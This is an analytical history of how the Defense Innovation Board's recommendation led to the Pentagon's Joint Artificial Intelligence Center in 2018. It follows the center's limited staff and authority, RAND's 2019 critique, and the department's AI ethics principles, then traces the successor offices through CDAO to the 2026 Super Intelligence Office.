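On 26 April 2018, the board received a classified half-hour briefing on the department's latest AI work. The Defense Innovation Board's *Meeting Agenda for April 26, 2018* (2018) lists the topic as "Catalyzing Innovations in Artificial Intelligence", which is nearly the title of Recommendation 5. On 27 June, Deputy Secretary Patrick Shanahan, Work's successor, signed a memo establishing the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center.

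Its overall goal was to speed up the delivery of AI, spread its use across the department and coordinate the work already going on. The law firm Covington (2018) summarized the four tasks that Patrick Shanahan set for it:

- It would run National Mission Initiatives, large projects that applied AI to a group of urgent and closely related problems shared by several parts of the military.
- It would build a common foundation of tools, shared data, reusable technology and expertise for the whole department.
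- It would work with other government bodies, companies and other partners to adapt AI to urgent military needs.
- It would help the secretary's office to write standards and rules for developing and delivering AI.

The center would report to Dana Deasy, the department's new chief information officer, rather than to Griffin. Griffin would "continue to promote development of new AI technologies", but the memo gave him no clear role in the center. Larry Lewis, director of the Center for Autonomy and AI at the research organization CNA, told Breaking Defense that the department would have to work this out over time.

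The memo required the services and agencies to coordinate any AI initiative that cost more than $15 million a year. Covington says they had to coordinate with the center, while Breaking Defense quotes a requirement to coordinate with Deasy. The difference may not have mattered much, because the center reported to Deasy. Each service or agency kept control of its smaller projects, and officials would review the threshold every year. Google's first Maven contract alone would have fallen below the threshold. The center could therefore expect to hear about the largest projects, but many of the 592 that Griffin had mentioned could have gone on without its involvement.

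Deasy had 30 days to consult the rest of the department and return with a list of initiatives, a staffing plan and a budget for the 2018 and 2019 fiscal years. The first initiatives, including Maven, which would move to the center, were to start within 90 days. The timetable was ambitious for an office without its own appropriation. Breaking Defense calculated that the 90-day deadline, 27 September, fell three days before the end of the fiscal year. Moving 2018 money from other uses might need congressional approval, and providing money for 2019 would require changing spending bills already before Congress.

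Patrick Shanahan also wrote, in the memo's first paragraph, that the department should pursue AI with a strong commitment to "military ethics and AI safety". The dispute at Google probably explains why he put this so early. In July, Brendan McCord, who led machine learning at DIUx, briefed the Defense Innovation Board on AI and the new center, according to Ferdinando (2018). The board took on the job of helping to write ethical principles for military AI. Covington linked this work to the department's experience with Google.

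### How far the board caused it

Several observers at the time, including GovAI, traced the center to the board. Work also connected the two, but he thought the department had been slow. "I wish it had not taken this long," he told Breaking Defense, adding that the board had made its recommendation nearly a year and a half earlier. That is about right if he was counting from the formal vote in January 2017, though almost 21 months had passed since the first presentation in October 2016.

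The speed of Maven's approval supports Work's complaint. He approved the project 22 days after Jack Shanahan described it to the board, even though it needed new software, labeled data and computing power. The center, by contrast, mainly needed someone to decide what it was for and who would run it. However, Work was deputy secretary for part of the delay. After leaving office, he was still only predicting that the department would create an "AI Center of Excellence", ExecutiveGov reported.

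Griffin's testimony is stronger evidence of the board's influence than the press coverage or Work's remarks, because Griffin was planning the center when he mentioned the board's recommendation. But he was sitting beside the board's chairman, so he probably mentioned it partly out of courtesy. The deputy secretary's July 2017 request to the board for a design is even stronger evidence, because it came before there was a finished center to take credit for. However, the only account of the request comes from the board's own director.

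The department had other reasons to act. It had roughly 600 separate projects, according to MeriTalk, and a defense secretary who learned of them might well have wanted an office to coordinate them even without the board's recommendation. It also had Maven, which gave the department a working example to build on and the center something to do immediately.

Competition with China was a third factor. Schmidt told the House committee that China had publicly set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. Work told Breaking Defense that he welcomed the center as a first response to the ambitions of China and, to a lesser degree, Russia to dominate the technology. Lewis compared China's approach to AI with the American effort to reach the moon, and Elsa Kania of the Center for a New American Security described a national strategy that combined companies, universities and the military. Lewis and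 Kania were outside analysts explaining why the center mattered, so their comments are weaker evidence of what persuaded Mattis. But rivalry with China had become a common argument for military AI, and the board was only one of the groups making it.

Congress seems less likely to have prompted the decision. Lawmakers wanted to give Maven more money, and several pressed witnesses about AI at a hearing in April, but Mattis had confirmed the center five days earlier. Google's withdrawal also came too late to be a reason for founding the center, although it probably affected what the memo said about ethics.

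The board's most distinctive contribution was the idea of one center for the whole department, which it proposed six months before Maven began and was still promoting when Mattis agreed. The board probably made the center come sooner, and it gave officials a proposal to adopt when they had their own reasons to want one. It had less influence over the center's form. The 90-day schedule and the first project resembled or came from Maven. The board had left open where to put the center, and the decision to place it under the chief information officer differed from what Griffin had expected ten weeks earlier.

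## How the center compared with the proposal, and what replaced it, 2018 to 2026

JAIC took on the coordinating role the board had proposed in Recommendation 5 but left most of the research to others. It began with borrowed staff and no control over the armed services' AI projects. Congress later moved it closer to the top of the department, and in 2022 the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) absorbed it. In November 2026 the department renamed that office the Super Intelligence Office.

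### Putting AI to use

The board had wanted a center that promoted applied research, but JAIC's main job was to put existing technology into service. Dana Deasy and Lisa Porter, Griffin's deputy, explained the division of labor to a House subcommittee on 11 December 2018. JAIC would handle the near term. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), formerly DIUx, would look for commercial technology that could be ready in a year or two, and DARPA would do the long-term research. According to the hearing transcript, *Department of Defense's Artificial Intelligence Structure, Investments, and Applications* (House Armed Services Committee, 2019), DARPA planned to spend $2 billion over five years, partly on making AI harder to fool. Porter described how researchers had put tape on a stop sign and made an AI system read it as a speed limit.

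This was closer to the center Schmidt had described to Congress in April 2018 than to the one the board had proposed in January 2017.

JAIC began with two modest projects. One used AI to predict when H-60 helicopters would need maintenance, and the other adapted Project Maven's tools to help emergency workers respond to wildfires and hurricanes. A third, on detecting intruders in military networks, was due to start in the 2020 fiscal year. In his written statement for the hearing, *Department of Defense's Artificial Intelligence Structure, Investments, and Applications* (Deasy, 2018), Deasy also counted Maven among the early initiatives, but Maven kept its own budget.

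Some of this work began at DIU, which tested commercial products and passed the successful ones to JAIC for use across the services. Early results from a DIU trial suggested that AI could cut unscheduled maintenance on the Air Force's E-3 surveillance plane by 28 percent across six of its systems. This handover resembled the board's idea of a broker that would move prototypes into regular use. DIU also ran a contest in 2018 to find algorithms that could identify objects in overhead images, and responders used the winning algorithm to find flooded areas and blocked roads after Hurricane Florence. Carter had announced a DIUx prize challenge on computer vision two years earlier, so that part of his plan seems to have continued outside the center.

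JAIC had weaker ties to universities than to companies. Deasy told the House subcommittee that JAIC would have a headquarters near Washington and smaller sites next to universities, but he was still choosing the locations. In 2019 the Army already had an AI hub at Carnegie Mellon University, and the Air Force had a similar partnership with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Nearly 400 companies attended an AI industry day that JAIC helped to organize in late 2018.

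The center's main exchange program was inside the military. It brought in ten skilled people from the services and planned to pair them with experienced data scientists, then send them back to spread what they had learned. This served the board's aim of building expertise across the department, though it differed from the tours in industry that McRaven had suggested for computer specialists.

### Staff, money and authority

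JAIC had nearly 30 people in December 2018. Jack Shanahan, who had moved from Maven to become its first director, told a Senate subcommittee in March 2019 that it had 30 and would have more than 50 within five months. The initial team were all on loan from other parts of the department, because JAIC would not receive permanent posts until fiscal year 2020. Many of the first staff were officers on six-month assignments, which is a poor way to build lasting expertise.

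Funding was less of a problem, at least in the budget request. The department asked Congress for $268 million for JAIC in 2020, compared with $250 million for Maven and $409 million for DARPA's AI work, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Artificial Intelligence Initiatives Within the Department of Defense* (2021), the transcript of the March hearing. About $30 million of the JAIC money would support six to ten projects led by the services and other parts of the department. A request of this size for an office of 30 people arguably met the board's call for a "well-resourced" organization.

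But JAIC could not easily use the money to hire the people it most needed. Shanahan asked Congress for relief from a federal pay cap of $166,500 and for permission to offer bonuses to employees who joined from elsewhere in the department.

JAIC's authority over projects it did not run was even weaker. The founding memo's $15 million rule let JAIC coordinate the services' larger projects, but Deasy wrote that JAIC would control neither the projects nor their funding. Nine months after the memo, Shanahan said the coordination rule was "not fully in place yet". He counted 511 projects across the department in 2018 that had AI as their main focus, and he wanted to know what they were for. The count was uncertain because Deasy thought some of the department's supposed AI projects were really business analytics.

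Shanahan therefore planned to attract the services with money, shared data and ready-made tools. He told the senators that he had the authority he needed, but reserved the right to come back after a year "and make a different case".

### RAND's study

Congress ordered a study of military AI in the defense authorization act for 2019, and in December 2018 Shanahan asked the research organization RAND to assess the department's readiness. Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues (2019) based *The Department of Defense Posture for Artificial Intelligence* on 59 interviews in the department, nine elsewhere in the federal government, 25 in industry and nine in universities. They also wrote six historical case studies and reviewed the department's AI spending, though the spending review is not public. They found the department "significantly challenged" in all six areas they assessed: organization, development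 of AI, adoption of AI, openness to innovation, data and talent.

The RAND team concluded that the department had made it "exceedingly difficult" for JAIC to succeed. People inside and outside the department did not understand what JAIC was for. Some interviewees thought it should be a library of good practice, others a center of excellence with a few specific tasks, and others an agency that reported directly to the secretary or the deputy secretary. The team thought the confusion was more than a communication problem, because the department itself had not decided what it wanted JAIC to be.

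JAIC also had no power to direct spending or stop a project that conflicted with the department's strategy. It could catalogue the services' work, but the team doubted that a catalogue would do much to spread AI. The team said it had no basis for judging whether JAIC had enough money, but it was concerned that JAIC had no long-term funding commitment. It also could not establish whether JAIC was able to submit its own multiyear budget requests.

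Tarraf and colleagues proposed two remedies. One was to give JAIC authority over the services' AI budgets and staff, which would probably need help from Congress. The other was to strengthen an AI office in each service and form a council of those offices' leaders, chaired by JAIC's director, who would take disputes to the deputy secretary.

The case for a strong central office came mainly from industry. One interviewee said that centralizing at the start had been essential to their company's success, and that spreading the work out too early would probably have damaged it. The case against was that the department is more like a conglomerate than a single company, and the services have a long history of independence. Congress had also deliberately moved power over purchasing from the secretary's office to the services in 2018. The team acknowledged that JAIC could help by setting standards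 and sharing good practice, but thought this would be too slow on its own. It also expected a successful center to become unnecessary once the rest of the department could use AI without it, though probably not for ten years or more.

JAIC paid for the study, so the study's recommendation of a more powerful JAIC deserves some suspicion. But the team's main finding contradicted what JAIC's director had told the Senate a few months earlier, and Deasy's description of the coordination rule also clearly showed the weakness. The interviews are better evidence of confusion about JAIC's role than of how well its projects worked, which the public part of the study did not measure.

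### Had the board seen the problems coming?

The board had warned about a shortage of talent, scattered data and posts without power, but mostly in its other recommendations.

Recommendation 2 concerned talent. In a written answer after the December 2018 hearing, Deasy estimated that the department needed several thousand people with specific AI skills and suggested a career track for computer scientists, as the board had in January 2017. Shanahan called himself the "strongest possible proponent" of having the services treat such skills as a core competency, but the services were legally responsible for training, so he could only encourage them. RAND's interviewers found that the Army and Navy were considering an AI specialty, while the Air Force and Marines were not.

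The board's twelfth recommendation, in 2017, was about data. Deasy predicted that data would be the problem "hitting us over and over again", and it soon was. He had chosen the H-60 partly because it had enough data to train algorithms, but Shanahan later reported that maintenance records were often missing, wrong or not detailed enough. Tarraf and colleagues found that some staff held on to data because it gave them influence, much as Bess Dopkeen had told the board in April 2017. Shared data could also be hard to interpret. An Army database might list the number of tanks at a base, for instance, without making clear whether that included broken ones.

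The board also understood that a post without money or authority could achieve very little, but it applied that lesson only to the chief innovation officer. The department then created an AI center with the weakness Pahlka had described. The board could not have forced the department to create a stronger center, but it could have recommended one.

The proposal gave much less warning about testing. Tarraf and colleagues found that methods for checking AI were "nowhere close" to ensuring that it would work safely, especially where failures could kill people. They wanted every AI project to set aside money for testing.

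### Principles for military AI

In July 2018 the department asked the board to propose principles for the use of AI. The board spent more than a year on them and held public sessions where anyone could raise concerns. JAIC contributed its views. The board approved the principles on 31 October 2019, and the department adopted a version of them in February 2020.

The five principles were that military AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable" meant, among other things, that people should be able to shut down a system that behaved in unintended ways.

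The principles are a clearer case of the board's influence than the center, because the department asked for the advice, received a specific text and adopted something close to it within four months. Applying them was harder than adopting them. The department was promising reliable AI only months after RAND had found that nobody knew how to test for it properly. It was also unclear who would enforce the principles. Shanahan had told the Senate that responsibility for ethical use would be "widely shared" among developers, trainers, leaders and users, with JAIC helping to write the policies.

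### From JAIC to the Super Intelligence Office

Congress dealt with part of the problem RAND had described. The defense authorization act for 2021 made JAIC's director report to the deputy secretary instead of the chief information officer, and gave JAIC limited authority to sign its own contracts. The new reporting line gave the director a more powerful sponsor, but the act did not give JAIC control of the services' budgets, which was the main feature of RAND's first option.

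In 2022 the department merged JAIC with the Defense Digital Service and the offices responsible for data and analytics to form CDAO, whose chief also reported to the deputy secretary. The merger made sense because JAIC had learned from its first projects that the people building AI depended on other offices to fix the data. It also ended JAIC as a separate organization after about four years, when RAND had expected a central AI office to need ten or more.

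In August 2025 the department placed CDAO under the under secretary for research and engineering, where, in April 2018, Griffin had expected the original center to go. The move brought the AI office closer to DARPA and the department's other researchers, which suited the board's idea of a center that would both research and field AI. But it put an extra official between the AI office and the deputy secretary, ending the direct reporting line that Congress had given JAIC.

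Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth went further in January 2026, when he issued a new AI strategy and reorganized the department's technology offices. He wanted the military to adopt AI much faster and become an "AI-first" force. The reorganization made the under secretary responsible for decisions that had previously gone through several overlapping committees. RAND had heard a similar argument for central control from industry, but the reorganization centralized power in the under secretary rather than in the AI office.

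The latest change was mostly to the name. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence", and on 13 November the department renamed CDAO the Super Intelligence Office. Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026) quotes Cameron Stanley, who runs the office, as saying that it had "moved beyond experimental prototypes". *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) notes that the new name did not mark a technical breakthrough. The office's existing programs and contracts were to continue as before.

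The office's work has grown a great deal since JAIC's helicopter project. It now oversees the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven and was built by the software company Palantir. Commanders use the system to follow events on the battlefield, combine intelligence and direct forces. Its use spread quickly across the military in 2026.

It had become harder to find out who was in charge of that work. By late November the office's website named only Stanley and his deputy, and Pentagon spokespeople would not say who ran the Maven Smart System. An anonymous source told Vincent that the Army colonel who had been running it no longer did, and that several other senior posts were empty. Savan Kong, a former Pentagon official who now runs an AI company, said reorganizing was normal but that who leads Maven "isn't a minor detail". The office's purpose is clearer than JAIC's was in 2019,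 when RAND's interviewees were unsure what the center was for. But companies, Congress and the troops who use the office's software have less public information about who is accountable for it.

### What happened to the board

The Defense Innovation Board outlasted JAIC. Lloyd Austin, who became defense secretary in 2021, suspended the board along with the department's other advisory boards and later revived it with Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York, as chairman. In January 2025 the board urged the incoming Trump administration to give DIU a larger budget (Albon, *Trump's Pentagon should expand innovation hub, tech panel says*, 2025). The board had also asked for more money for DIU eight years earlier, in Recommendation 7.

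In early 2026 the department merged the board with the Defense Science Board, a much older panel of technical advisers, to create the Science, Technology, and Innovation Board.
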